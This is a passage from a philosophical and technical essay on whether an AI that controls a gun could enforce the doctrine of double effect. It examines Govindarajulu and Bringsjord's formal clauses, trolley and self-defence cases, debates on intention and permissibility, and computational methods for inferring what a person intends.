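F3a requires positive proof of a good intention, which limits the effect of F3b's leniency. If the machine sees a man raise a gun and has no premise about what he intends, he passes F3b but fails F3a, and the gun locks whether he is an attacker or a defender. F3b's leniency matters only once the machine has proved that he intends something good. For example, he may be defending himself but also have decided to use the opportunity to kill an old enemy. If the machine does not know about the grudge, he passes F3b. Under the strict clause he would fail, but so would an ordinary defender,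 unless the machine could prove that the defender had no such plan.

A time limit on the prover can lock a defender's gun at F3a, but it can also let an attacker pass F3b, because F3b counts as satisfied if the prover stops before it finds a proof of a bad intention. A slower computer would make both errors more likely.

### Harm as a means

C4 requires the machine to tell a means from a side effect, and neither the event calculus nor DCEC has a way to express this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add an operator, ▷, pronounced "means", which holds between an earlier effect and a later one. To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect:

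1. List every entity that the description of the harm names. For dead(P3), this is just P3.
2. Delete from the premises every formula that mentions one of those entities.
3. Check whether the remaining premises prove that the good effect no longer happens. If they do, the harm was a means to it.

When the agent pushes P3, the formula describing the push contains P3, so step 2 deletes it. Without the push, the trolley kills P1 and P2, so the death of P3 was a means to saving them. When the agent throws the switch, the formula describing that act refers only to the trolley and the tracks, so step 2 leaves it in place. P1 and P2 still live, so the death of P3 was a side effect.

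The published formula for this test contains another error. It keeps the premises that mention the entities and removes the rest, which is the opposite of what the accompanying explanation describes. The method also assumes that each thing has only one name. If Moe is also called "the owner of the knife", the machine could delete every formula about Moe and keep those about the owner of the knife. For that case, the paper gives a second version of step 2, which also deletes formulas that use any other name the premises prove refers to the same thing.

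Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and mention the case of someone who hits a window with a bat. The cause and the effect both involve the window. If we delete everything about the window, it does not break, but we learn nothing about what the blow did.

Self-defence has the same difficulty. To test whether the attacker's death is a means to the defender's survival, the machine deletes everything about the attacker. This also removes the attack, so the defender survives without firing. The test therefore classifies the death as a side effect, which is the verdict Aquinas would want, but for a bad reason. Suppose the defender has already disarmed his attacker and then kills him so that he cannot come back tomorrow. Now the death is plainly the means to safety, but the test still classifies it as a side effect, because the defender would also be safe tomorrow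 if the attacker did not exist.

The test can also make the opposite mistake and count a side effect as a means. This happens if a friend hands the defender a gun, and the defender's shot passes through the attacker and kills the friend. Nobody used the friend's death for anything. But deleting everything about the friend also deletes the gun, and without the gun the defender dies, so the test counts the friend's death as a means to the defender's survival. To avoid this, a machine would have to remove only the harm and leave everything else about the victim in place. It needs to know what the harm itself caused, not just what would be missing if the victim had never existed.

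Other implementations require that causal knowledge as input. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe HERA, a software library that lets a robot apply several ethical principles, including double effect, to situations represented as "causal agency models". The program therefore does not have to guess at causes by deleting names. A machine in a car park can use this approach only if it has some way to build the model.

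F4 also differs from F3b when the machine lacks knowledge. It requires Γ ⊢ ¬▷(…), a proof that the harm is *not* a means, for every pair of a bad effect and a good one. So if the machine does not know how the two are connected, the action should fail. But the definition of ▷ specifies only when the premises prove that a harm is a means, not what would prove that it isn't. A program could treat every failure to prove that a harm is a means as proof that it is a side effect. F4 would then be as lenient as F3b, because missing premises about causes would count in the person's favour.

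For planning programs, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a different definition, based on the plan instead of the world. One effect is a means to another if an action in the plan needs the first effect as a precondition and a later action produces the second. This is closer to the ordinary idea of using something as a means, but it is too broad. If a robot's plan is to unlock the door and then boil the kettle, having the key counts as a means to boiling the water. To apply this definition to a person, the machine would have to know every step of the person's plan, which is more than knowing one intention.

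### The switch and the push

The simulations start with the trolley at position 0, moving one position per moment. P1 stands at position 4 and P2 at position 5, so without any action the trolley kills them at moments 4 and 5. The agent can divert the trolley at position 3 or push P3 onto position 3. The times below are in seconds.

| | Premises | Event calculus, no action | Event calculus, with action | Check of F4 | Verdict |
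|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 | 1.116 | 0.49 | passes |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 | 0.801 | 0.055 | fails F4 |

The event calculus runs provide what the machine needs to check F2. The two actions differ only on F4, so the push fails because P3's death is a means. This matches the intended verdict, and a computer can reach it very quickly for a problem this small.

But the push passes F3b only because nothing in the premises yields an intention to kill P3. R14 yields only an intention to save P1 and P2. If an intention covers means as well as ends, a man who uses P3's death to stop the trolley intends that death, and the push should also fail F3b. He might object that he intended only the collision, a reply philosophers have argued about at length. The published definition does not connect the operators ▷ and I, so proving that a harm is a means does not prove that anyone intends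 it.

This gap between means and intentions is useful to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord in one respect, because Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect depends on it. That doctrine permits some acts in which a harm serves as a means, provided the agent does not intend the harm. But it would be a risky choice for a supervising machine. Without a ban on harm as a means, the machine would have to rely on F3b to identify everyone who uses a harm to get what he wants, and F3b is satisfied whenever the machine cannot prove a bad intention.

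### Regret and unavoidable acts

C5 concerns what the agent would prefer if things were otherwise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take it from the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian and argue that it does not follow from C1 through C4, because none of those clauses has subjunctive content. They restate C5 as the condition that the action is unavoidable.

Regret and unavoidability are separate conditions, and a person can meet either without the other. A man who has waited years for an excuse to shoot his neighbour may be attacked by him and have no way to escape. His shot is unavoidable, but he does not wish he were somewhere else. Another man may sincerely regret having to shoot when he could simply drive away. To check for regret, the machine has to know what the person would prefer if his situation were different. It also has to know his alternatives, such as an unlocked car or an open exit,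 to check whether the act is unavoidable.

F5, the formal version, does not exist. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it for future work in 2017 because reasoning about counterfactuals is computationally hard, and Bringsjord and colleagues did so again in 2021. So in the second gun simulation, the prover cleared the police to fire without applying the clause about whether they could have avoided shooting. In the car park, that omission could matter a great deal, because anyone assessing a man's claim of self-defence would soon ask whether he could have escaped.

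### The attacker and the defender

Suppose the attacker in the car park wants the other person dead and gains nothing good by it, while the defender wants only to survive and cannot escape. Each fires one shot that would kill its target. The table applies the clauses to both shots, assuming the machine knows all the facts. As in the trolley simulations, each death has a utility of −1.

| Clause | What the machine must know | Attacker | Defender |
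|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | whether the code forbids the shot | fails | passes, if the code allows self-defence |
| C2 | who dies with the shot and without it, and how bad each death is | fails (−1) | **fails (0)** |
| C3a | whether he aims at something good | fails | passes |
| C3b | whether he aims at the death | fails | passes |
| C4 | whether the death brings about the good effect | passes, as there is no good effect | passes |
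| C5 | what he would prefer, and whether he could avoid firing | fails | passes |

Surprisingly, the defender fails C2. He saves one life and takes one, so the sum is 0, and F2 requires more than 0.5. The police in the second gun simulation pass C2 because killing one gunman to save four officers scores +3 per moment on the same utilities. A person who defends only himself against a single attacker can never pass if every death counts the same.

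An engineer could fix this by giving the attacker's death a smaller negative value, such as −0.4, so that the defender scores +0.6 and passes. But to apply this value, the machine must already know which man is the attacker, and that is what it was supposed to determine.

The table also shows that the two stated requirements cover little of the test. Knowing whether the act is forbidden settles C1. Knowing the man's intentions settles C3a and C3b, once the machine knows which effects are good and which are bad. Neither requirement mentions what the other clauses need. C2 needs a prediction of the effects and a value for each, C4 needs the causal relations between them, and C5 needs a counterfactual about the man and a list of his options.

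The history of the list explains most of the omissions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord introduced it by asking whether a checker that already has a system *and a utility function* can verify that the system complies. They answered that it needs more information, some of which the gray box requirement lists. They took the utility function as given, while acknowledging in a footnote that learning one may be very hard. After showing that a planning program meets the gray box requirement, they wrote that a definition of ▷ was still needed. When Bringsjord and colleagues applied this admittedly partial list to humans, they omitted the discussion of what else a checker must have.

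### Beliefs about beliefs

All of this concerns what is actually forbidden and what actually happens. Govindarajulu and colleagues gave a revised version in 2019, which they call DDE*, and it changes what the machine has to find out:

- C1 becomes: when he acts, the agent *believes* that the action is not forbidden.
- C2 becomes: when he acts, the agent *believes* that its net utility exceeds γ.
- C3a and C3b now refer explicitly to his intentions at the time of the action.
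- C4 gains an exception: he may use a harm as a means if he *knows* that it falls only on himself.
- C5 is unchanged.

C4 has an exception because the original doctrine condemns self-sacrifice. If a man throws himself in front of the trolley to stop it, his death is a means, just as P3's death was when the agent pushed him.

Under DDE*, the machine needs beliefs about a person's beliefs. For C1, it must establish K(m, t, B(h, t, ¬O(h, t, σ, ¬φ))), which means that machine m knows that the man h believes φ is not forbidden to him. For the exception in C4, it must know what he knows about who will be hurt. This is a substantial addition. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still lists an architecture that combines ethical theories with learning as an open challenge, and says that agents will have to deal with the beliefs and intentions of others.

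In another way DDE* asks for less. The machine no longer needs to know whether the shot is forbidden, only whether the man thinks so. A fanatic who is sure that he may kill, and that the world will be better for it, passes C1 and C2, and the machine has to stop him with C3b or C4. A man who shoots someone holding a toy gun, in the honest belief that it is real, can also pass C2, although his shot saved nobody. (Whether a judge should go by the facts or by the person's information is a dispute of its own.)

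The revised C1 is dangerously easy to meet because DCEC's rule for testimony has no exception for liars. The requirements in the gun proposal accept belief as well as knowledge, so a machine that followed DDE* could treat this clause as met if the man said he thought the shot was allowed. Bringsjord and colleagues do not take this approach. Their 2021 paper mentions variants of double effect but returns to the clauses about facts, and its requirement about forbiddenness fits those clauses rather than DDE*.

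### Knowing that an act complies

Even if the machine has checked every clause, K(m, t, DDE(Γ, σ, h, α, t, H)), "the machine knows that the man's shot complies with double effect", is not a formula of DCEC. The predicate DDE is defined by what Γ proves and does not prove, and DCEC has formulas about guns, beliefs and duties but none about its own proofs. The formulas inside the clauses do belong to DCEC, so the program that runs the prover can test them one at a time and combine the results into a verdict, which exists only in that program, outside the logic.

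Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that anyone can add a new symbol to DCEC and define it as the conjunction of F1 to F4. Combining that symbol with the operators for knowledge and belief is harder. They would like to write that a knows that b knows that c's action complies, but they concede that deriving such a statement efficiently may be difficult. They also warn that a logic with a predicate for provability needs care. Such a logic may allow sentences that refer to themselves, such as "This sentence has no proof."

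An AI guarding a gun on its own doesn't need such formulas, because it only has to lock the gun or leave it alone. In the El Paso scenario, however, several AIs guard guns at once. If the AI on one Ranger's gun has cleared a shot, the AI on the next may need to know this, and whether the first AI had seen the attacker's knife. The 2017 version of DCEC doesn't let one AI reason about whether another has found a shot compliant.

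The guards might also disagree without any of them making a mistake. Γ is part of the predicate, so whether an action complies depends on the premises, and each guard has its own. Suppose two guards can both prove that a Ranger intends to save a bystander, but only one guard's premises include his statement that he means to kill the suspect whatever happens. If that guard can use the statement to prove a bad intention, his shot fails F3b for that guard and passes for the other.

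## Does permissibility depend on intention at all?

Suppose the guard that knows about the Ranger's threat locks the Ranger's gun, and the suspect then kills the bystander. The Ranger's shot would have prevented this, and the only thing wrong with it would have been his reason for firing. Some philosophers would call the lock a terrible mistake, because they think a person's intentions do not affect what he may do. If they are right, a machine can judge an act without knowing what anyone intends by it, and should not be required to know intentions.

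### The two bombers

The argument that permissibility depends on intention usually starts with two bombers who are treated differently under the doctrine of double effect. In Michael Bratman's version, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Terror Bomber bombs a school to damage the enemy's morale, while Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant next to a school, knowing that the blast will kill the children. Both raids weaken the enemy equally, but most people think that Terror Bomber acts wrongly and that Strategic Bomber may be acting permissibly. Their intentions seem to be the only possible explanation for the difference.

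Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a moral theory had to be shallow if it didn't distinguish what people intend from what they only foresee. *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* (Cavanaugh, 2014) quotes the passage in which she coined the word "consequentialism" for theories that make people as responsible for what they foresee as for what they intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot, whose examples gave rise to the trolley problem, is among those who took people's verdicts on trolley cases as evidence that they follow the principle of double effect without stating it.

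None of this explains why intention should matter. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) suggests that Terror Bomber offensively presumes that the children are available for his purposes. Strategic Bomber has no use for the children, and his plan would work just as well if the school were empty.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a rationale for the doctrine from natural law theory, which bases morality on respect for basic human goods such as life, knowledge and friendship. A person who chooses to destroy one of these goods, even regretfully and as a means, sets his will against it, while someone who accepts the same damage as a side effect need not. Moschella adds that everyone can always obey a rule against intended damage, but nobody could obey a rule against all foreseen damage, because pursuing one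 good always means neglecting others. Staying in to finish a paper, for example, may hurt a friendship.

### Changing only the intention

The bombers differ in more than their intentions, since one aims at a plant and the other at a school. Di Nucci argues in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the example leaves too much unspecified, so another difference between the situations may explain our verdicts. Uwe Steinhoff tried to remove the other differences. In one of his pairs of cases, which Moschella discusses, a private person with a just cause throws a grenade in front of a pedestrian, intending the pedestrian's death in one version and only foreseeing it in the other. Steinhoff sees no difference in how justifiable the two throws are.

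Moschella replies that the example does not specify the just cause, or why the thrower could not wait for the pedestrian to move on, so both throws may seem unjustified. Another pair, which Steinhoff takes from Alexander Sarch, has a similar weakness. Alan burns down a house for money, knowing that someone inside will die, while Bobby burns it down because his client is paying for the death. Moschella agrees that they are equally guilty, but points out that, under double effect, an act can be wrong even if the harm is not intended. I think she is right that these pairs prove little. To test the doctrine, we need an act that would be permissible without the bad intention.

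Moschella gives a better example of her own. A trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, a politician whose policies you think are harmful. In one version you divert it only to save the five, and in the other you also intend the politician's death, to end those policies. Moschella thinks the first act is right and the second wrong. She asks us to imagine honestly explaining each act to the politician's widower.

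The widower would care why his wife was killed, but he might hate someone who killed her for political reasons and still accept that somebody had to divert the trolley. The example is also awkward for a machine guarding the switch, because the machine cannot improve the person's intentions. It can only lock the switch, and then five people die instead of one.

### The Prime Minister's answer

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon adapts an example from Judith Thomson. You are the Prime Minister of a country at war, and a commander asks you whether a raid is permissible. The raid should destroy a munitions plant and will kill a certain number of civilians, whose deaths will probably also undermine public support for the war on the other side. It would be odd to reply that the answer depends on whether he would intend the deaths or merely foresee them.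 You would more likely ask how important the plant is and whether he could destroy it with fewer deaths.

Thomson also discusses a dying patient who wants the only drug that will relieve his pain, though it will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and gives the drug with relish. Thomson thinks this is a serious moral fault in the doctor, but that it doesn't follow that the patient should have to wait for a kinder one. She argues that defenders of double effect confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad.

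Scanlon refines this explanation. He says it is not obvious that killing as a means shows a worse character than accepting the same deaths as a side effect of pursuing a goal. He thinks the mistake comes from confusing two uses of moral principles. A person deciding what to do uses a principle to find out which features of his situation count for or against an act. Afterwards, other people can use the same principle to assess how well he decided.

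Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. Looking back, we may say that he was wrong to treat profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he should keep the promise, we would have said "because you promised", not "because you would be acting for profit". *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) reviews the 2008 book in which Scanlon calls the first judgment a critical use of a principle and the second a deliberative use. Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect seems plausible because people answer the deliberative question, "may I do this?", with a critical judgment about how someone decided.

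Scanlon then has to explain why terror bombing is wrong. He assumes that the rules of war permit deadly force only if it is aimed at a military objective, the attackers take precautions to protect civilians, and the expected civilian deaths are proportionate to the objective. Destroying the plant is a military objective, but killing schoolchildren is not, even if their deaths would end the war sooner. If a raid on the plant will also terrify the public, it is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. An AI applying these rules would need detailed information about the plant and the surrounding streets, but would not need to know what the pilot thinks or intends.

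The same approach works in a hospital. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save five patients, but a sixth needs the whole supply to survive. The staff may give it to the five. But if the five need organs instead, it seems plainly wrong for the staff to withhold the drug so that the sixth patient will die and his organs become available. Double effect explains the difference by the staff's intention that he die. On Scanlon's account, the staff can be excused from treating him because other people need the drug, but not because they need his body. A machine in charge of the drug cabinet could distinguish the cases without knowing anyone's intentions, by checking whether the drug goes to five other patients or stays on the shelf.

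Scanlon treats self-defence as an exception to this limit, because a person has a strong claim not to be killed by someone else's body. On this account, the man in the car park may fire because the other person is attacking him, even if he is also glad of the chance to kill an old enemy. His gladness gives the machine no reason to lock his gun.

### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

Defenders of double effect can deny that they are confusing whether an act is permissible with how well the agent deliberated. Suppose Strategic Bomber hardly thinks about the children, while Terror Bomber agonises for weeks before concluding that their deaths will save more lives. A defender can consistently say that Strategic Bomber deliberated worse but that only Terror Bomber's raid is impermissible.

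Moschella objects that Scanlon assumes what he needs to prove. She argues that he has not shown that the rules of war are independent of intention until he can explain, without mentioning intention, why destroying a plant can justify killing when demoralising a population cannot. Cavanaugh adds that terrorising civilians often brings a military advantage. Churchill and Arthur Harris, who organised the bombing of German cities, saw it mainly as a way of fighting the enemy. Scanlon could extend his answer about the hospital, that people's bodies are not resources on which everyone has an equal claim. That would explain why the children's deaths cannot count as a benefit of the raid. But he admits that he has no full defence of the idea, and it comes close to Quinn's complaint about treating victims as available.

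In the 2008 book, Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to alternatives a person can choose between, and that people cannot choose which considerations to see as reasons. His example is a woman who hates a man in need of rescue. She saves him only because his heir is her political rival and would spend the inheritance on a campaign. According to Scanlon, if bad intentions made acts impermissible, we would have to tell her not to save him.

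Cavanaugh answers with Aquinas's example of a man who has a duty to give alms but would give them only out of vanity. The man does wrong whether or not he gives, and he has himself to blame. Cavanaugh thinks the hateful rescue is obligatory, and therefore permissible, but also defective, because defective agents produce defective acts. This verdict on the woman is coherent, but a machine that can only block or allow the rescue has to allow it. On Cavanaugh's view, a Ranger who has a duty to save the bystander may fire despite his bad intention. Shooting in self-defence is usually optional, however, so an intention to kill could still make it impermissible.

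Lillehammer is also unconvinced by the argument from choice. If people cannot choose their ends because they can adopt only ends they see reason to pursue, it seems they cannot choose their means either, since they adopt those for reasons too. In that case, no act that serves as a means to an end could be impermissible.

Lillehammer offers better cases than the terror and strategic bombers for the view that permissibility can depend on intention. In one, someone truthfully tells your friends that judges threw you out of a talent contest in disgust, and does so only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks this aim is part of what the act is, and enough to explain why it is wrong. He also imagines a bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. Even if terror bombing and strategic bombing were morally equal, this bomber's aim could still make his raid wrong. In these cases the harm is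 the person's end, while the usual objections to double effect concern harm as a means.

Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, defends the view that intentions never matter to permissibility in their own right, but thinks the best-known arguments for it fail. These include the charge of confusion, the argument from choice and the argument that it is odd to consult one's own intentions. He thinks the strongest evidence for the view is that nobody has successfully explained why intentions should matter. That is a reason to doubt double effect, but it is weaker than the refutation Thomson thought she had.

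### Seeming dead

Even if intention does affect permissibility, we still have to determine exactly what a person intends. Terror Bomber can claim that he intends only for the children to seem dead, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. His plan requires only that the enemy believe they are dead, so it would work just as well if they lay still until the surrender and then got up. This claim sounds absurd because seeming dead is so close, in the circumstances, to being dead. But it is hard to say how close two effects must be before intending one counts as intending the other, a difficulty philosophers call the closeness problem.

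The problem is especially serious for Moschella, who counts as intended only the end and the means that a person's plan needs. On her view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast but not to die, even though his death is almost certain. She accepts that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley doesn't intend the man's death either, but says the push is wrong because it is unfair. She still holds that Terror Bomber aims at the civilians' deaths. But he could describe his plan in the same way as the pusher, and she would then have to condemn his raid as unfair, without relying on an intention to kill.

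A definition of intention broad enough to cover Terror Bomber's killing of the children may also cover some killings in self-defence. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) imagines a man in a car park whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range, and finds it plausible that he intends only to incapacitate his attacker. But if Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means of making them seem dead, then perhaps the man intends to kill his attacker as a means of incapacitating him.

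On Quinn's account, the bomber exercises direct agency if he deliberately involves the children in his plan and this harms them, whether he intends their deaths or only the appearance of death. Quinn says that direct agency needs a stronger justification than harming people who play no part in the plan. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that killing in self-defence may also be direct agency, since the defender acts on his attacker in order to stop him. Quinn's principle is not absolute, so the killing could still be permissible, but something other than the defender's intention would have to justify it. The encyclopedia finds no clear solution to the closeness problem.

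More information about the man would not solve it. Suppose the machine read his entire plan and found the formula I(h, t, stopped(attacker)) but not I(h, t, dead(attacker)). It would still have to know whether, at this range and with this weapon, intending to stop the attacker counts as intending to kill him. DCEC leaves that open, so the programmer would have to decide.

People's moral views also influence how they ordinarily talk about intention. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about an effect intentionally when they disapprove of the effect. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a person who diverts a trolley towards a workman to spare a rare wildflower. We may feel that he intended the workman's death, though we would not say so if he had diverted the trolley to save five people. A machine trained on such judgments might learn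 to find bad intentions wherever people already think an act is wrong. Its findings would then not be independent evidence that the act is wrong.

### What the machine would have to find out

On one view, an intention can be what makes an act wrong. Shaw (2012), in *Double Effect in Beauchamp and Childress*, says that a person breaks the rule "do not kill" if he acts intending to bring about a death. Moschella applies the same idea to a man who shoots his assailant. The man commits homicide if he plans to save his life and rid the community of a dangerous criminal by killing the assailant. An identical-looking shot could be self-defence if he plans to incapacitate the assailant and get away. On this view, an AI must know the man's plan in some detail, not just that he is under attack, to tell whether the shot is forbidden.

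Even then, the machine should not necessarily lock the gun. A man may be acting wrongly when he defends himself in order to kill an enemy, but if the gun locks, his attacker will murder him. Someone who thinks that intentions can make acts wrong can therefore agree with Thomson that nobody should stop the doctor or the Ranger. To avoid intervening in such cases, the machine needs a further principle about which wrongs it should prevent and what harm it may allow in order to prevent them.

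Scanlon accepts, as Lillehammer reports, that intentions can have predictive significance, because what a person intends affects what his act is likely to lead to. Strategic Bomber would rather attack at night, when the school is empty, while Terror Bomber would wait for the morning. A defender who only wants to survive will probably stop shooting when his attacker drops the knife, but one with a grudge may not. Scanlon's objection to double effect gives an engineer no reason to ignore intentions altogether, because a machine that must act before the first shot has to predict what a person will do, and his intentions are some of the best evidence for that.

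Predicting what a man will do is a different task from establishing what he intends. An intention he has no means of carrying out may hardly matter, while a careless man with a loaded rifle can be dangerous without intending any harm. The AI would need to estimate the probability that a man will shoot someone without justification. Knowing his intention would improve the estimate, but so could other evidence, such as whether he keeps aiming after his attacker runs away.

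Scanlon also allows that intentions matter when people rely on them. He imagines describing his campaign strategy to a close friend who secretly intends to run for the same office. It would be wrong for her to let him go on, because he is confiding in her under a false belief that she could correct. A machine supervising their conversation would need to know what she intends, but only because he is relying on it.

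If intentions matter only for blame, an AI controlling a gun does not need to know them before it fires. A court may need to know afterwards whether the man was glad to kill his attacker (the law distinguishes several degrees of guilty mind), and the AI could help by keeping a record. Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give intention roughly this role. They argue that if people have strong moral rights, infringing one is usually wrong whether or not anyone intends it. In their example, two lifeguards can reach five drowning swimmers only by driving over an unconscious man. The lifeguards don't intend his death, and it wouldn't help them save the swimmers, but Kershnar and Kelly think they must stop because he has a right to his life. An AI in the lifeguards' car would have to know that he is in the road and that he has this right.

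Bringsjord and colleagues can accept much of this, because they claim only that a machine needs to know intentions to check compliance with double effect. The objection is to using double effect as the machine's ethical code, and an engineer can choose another. Even Moschella accepts that some rights, such as property rights, do not depend on intention. The blood-alcohol limit for drivers doesn't either, and the rule could be made more complicated without making intention relevant. If the legislature added an exception for a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital, the car would need to know whether the passenger was dying, but not what the driver hoped to gain from the trip.

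## Can a machine find out what a person intends?

A machine that enforces double effect must find out what the man in the car park is trying to achieve. DCEC can express the answer, but none of its rules derives a formula about his intentions from a camera's recording. Psychologists and computer scientists have instead defined intention in terms of a person's options, beliefs and preferences, and worked backwards from the person's behaviour to the beliefs and preferences that best explain it.

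### What the choice depends on

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a decision as an influence diagram, a network whose nodes stand for the choices a person can make, the states of the world that depend on them, and the value he places on those states. A program can use the diagram to calculate his best policy, which is the set of choices with the highest expected value for him, and to list the outcomes he foresees. To separate the outcomes he intends from the side effects, the program removes nodes and recalculates the policy. The intended outcomes are the smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal would change his best policy.

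Suppose a man diverts a trolley from five people to one. If we remove the one person's death from the diagram, he still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If we remove the five people, he doesn't throw it, because throwing it takes a little effort and now achieves nothing.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) reformulates this idea using causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable's value from the variables that cause it. It holds an outcome fixed instead of removing it. A person who does act *a* intends to affect an outcome if some alternative act becomes at least as good for him once that outcome is fixed at the value *a* would give it, because he would then have what he wanted from *a* without doing it.

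The full definition has two refinements, the first of which is for people with several aims. Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella, and would do so to kill either one alone. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. His intended outcomes are therefore the smallest *set* that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason to act, and this set contains both deaths. The second refinement is for actions that fail. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. When a person intends to affect something, he therefore intends only the result he most prefers among those he thinks possible.

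Two trolley cases can test the definition, one where a death is a side effect and one where it is a means. In the first, the side-track case, the man at the lever diverts the trolley from the five onto a separate track where one person stands. In the second, the loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley will still kill the five unless it hits the person on the loop and stops. If each death counts −1 and the act of pulling the lever counts −0.1 (invented values), pulling the lever scores −1.1 in both cases.

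| Case | Outcome held fixed | Score if he leaves the lever alone | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | the five survive | 0 | yes |
| Side track | the one person dies | −6 | no |
| Loop | the trolley hits the one person | −1 | yes |
| Loop | the one person dies | −6 | no |

In the loop case, the man who pulls the lever intends the collision because it stops the trolley, but he does not intend the resulting death, provided the model gives the collision and the death separate variables. Suppose it has only one variable, "the person dies", and that is what stops the trolley. Then, if the death is held fixed, the five are saved even if he doesn't pull the lever, so he intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, and think the single variable is appropriate if he cannot imagine hitting the person on the track without killing him. So the closeness problem remains,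 as a choice of variables that somebody has to make before the machine calculates anything.

The choice of variables could determine the result of the second gun simulation. If the model links the gunman's death directly to the officers' safety, the police intend his death, and their shot should fail the clause against intending bad effects. If the model includes a variable for stopping him, they intend only to stop him.

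The definition does handle two cases that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means, which deletes every formula about the victim, gets wrong. In the first, a defender kills an attacker he has already disarmed so that the attacker cannot return tomorrow. Fixing the death makes the shot unnecessary, so the definition correctly counts the death as intended. In the second, a defender's bullet also kills the friend who gave the defender the gun. Fixing the friend's death leaves the attacker alive and the defender still has to fire, so the definition correctly counts the friend's death as a side effect.

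The verdict also depends on which alternatives we compare with the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George and has no intention about his shoes, which would have stayed clean anyway. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to keep his shoes clean. Similarly, if the man in the car park could walk away but shoots because he would be ashamed to retreat, a machine that compares shooting only with standing still will miss that motive.

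Calculating the answer may be less of an obstacle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is very hard to compute, but show that it is manageable when only a few outcomes matter to the person, which is probably the case in a car park.

### What the law counts as intended

An engineer could take a definition from criminal law instead. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, does this for software that might act in ways that would be criminal for a human. In his definition of direct intent, an agent directly intends a result if:

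1. it could have acted otherwise;
2. it can observe or infer the result;
3. it foresees that its act can cause the result;
4. it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

In law, a person can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead follow ordinary speech when they say that a person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win but does not intend to. An agent also directly intends whatever it must bring about to achieve its aim. In 1960, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

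Oblique intent covers side effects that an act will almost certainly cause, or that will almost certainly occur if the agent achieves its aim. Ashton's example is a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers will probably survive if the bomb is unreliable enough, but they will almost certainly die if his plan works, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

A machine that used oblique intent to apply double effect would defeat the doctrine's purpose. Strategic Bomber knows that destroying the plant will kill the children, so he would obliquely intend their deaths, and so would a defender who knows that his shot will kill. Ashton's definition of direct intent has the same problem because of the second half of its fourth condition. Strategic Bomber satisfies it because he could have stayed at home, which was less likely to kill the children. He therefore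 meets all four conditions and *directly* intends their deaths, as does the insurance bomber, whose case was supposed to illustrate something weaker than direct intent. Ashton considers whether the condition is too strong and defends it as what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. That may be reasonable for a court deciding a murder case, but a machine that has to distinguish intended from foreseen harm needs a definition like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

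### Working back from what he does

Their definition requires the man's beliefs and the value he places on each outcome, which no camera records. Bayesian inverse planning is a method for estimating them. Planning goes from a goal to an act, and this method reverses it: the machine works out what he would probably do for each goal he might have, then favours the goals that make his actual behaviour likely. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) gives a formal version. If we assume for simplicity that his beliefs b do not change while the machine watches, the probability that he has goal g is

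P(g, b | a₁, a₂, …) ∝ P(g, b) × π(a₁ | g, b) × π(a₂ | g, b) × …

Here P(g, b) is the prior, the probability the machine assigns to goal g and beliefs b before it has seen him do anything, and π(a | g, b) is the probability that a person with that goal and those beliefs takes action a. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the machine must rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the man in the car park is either attacking or defending himself, and every number that follows is invented. The prior for attack is 0.20, which leaves 0.80 for defence. He raises his gun. An attacker would do this with probability 0.9 and a defender with probability 0.6:

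- attack: 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18
- defence: 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48
- probability of attack: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) ≈ 0.27

Raising the gun has hardly changed the picture, because defenders often do it too. Then the other person backs away and the man follows. An attacker would do this with probability 0.7, but a defender with probability only 0.05:

- attack: 0.27 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19
- defence: 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04
- probability of attack: about 0.84

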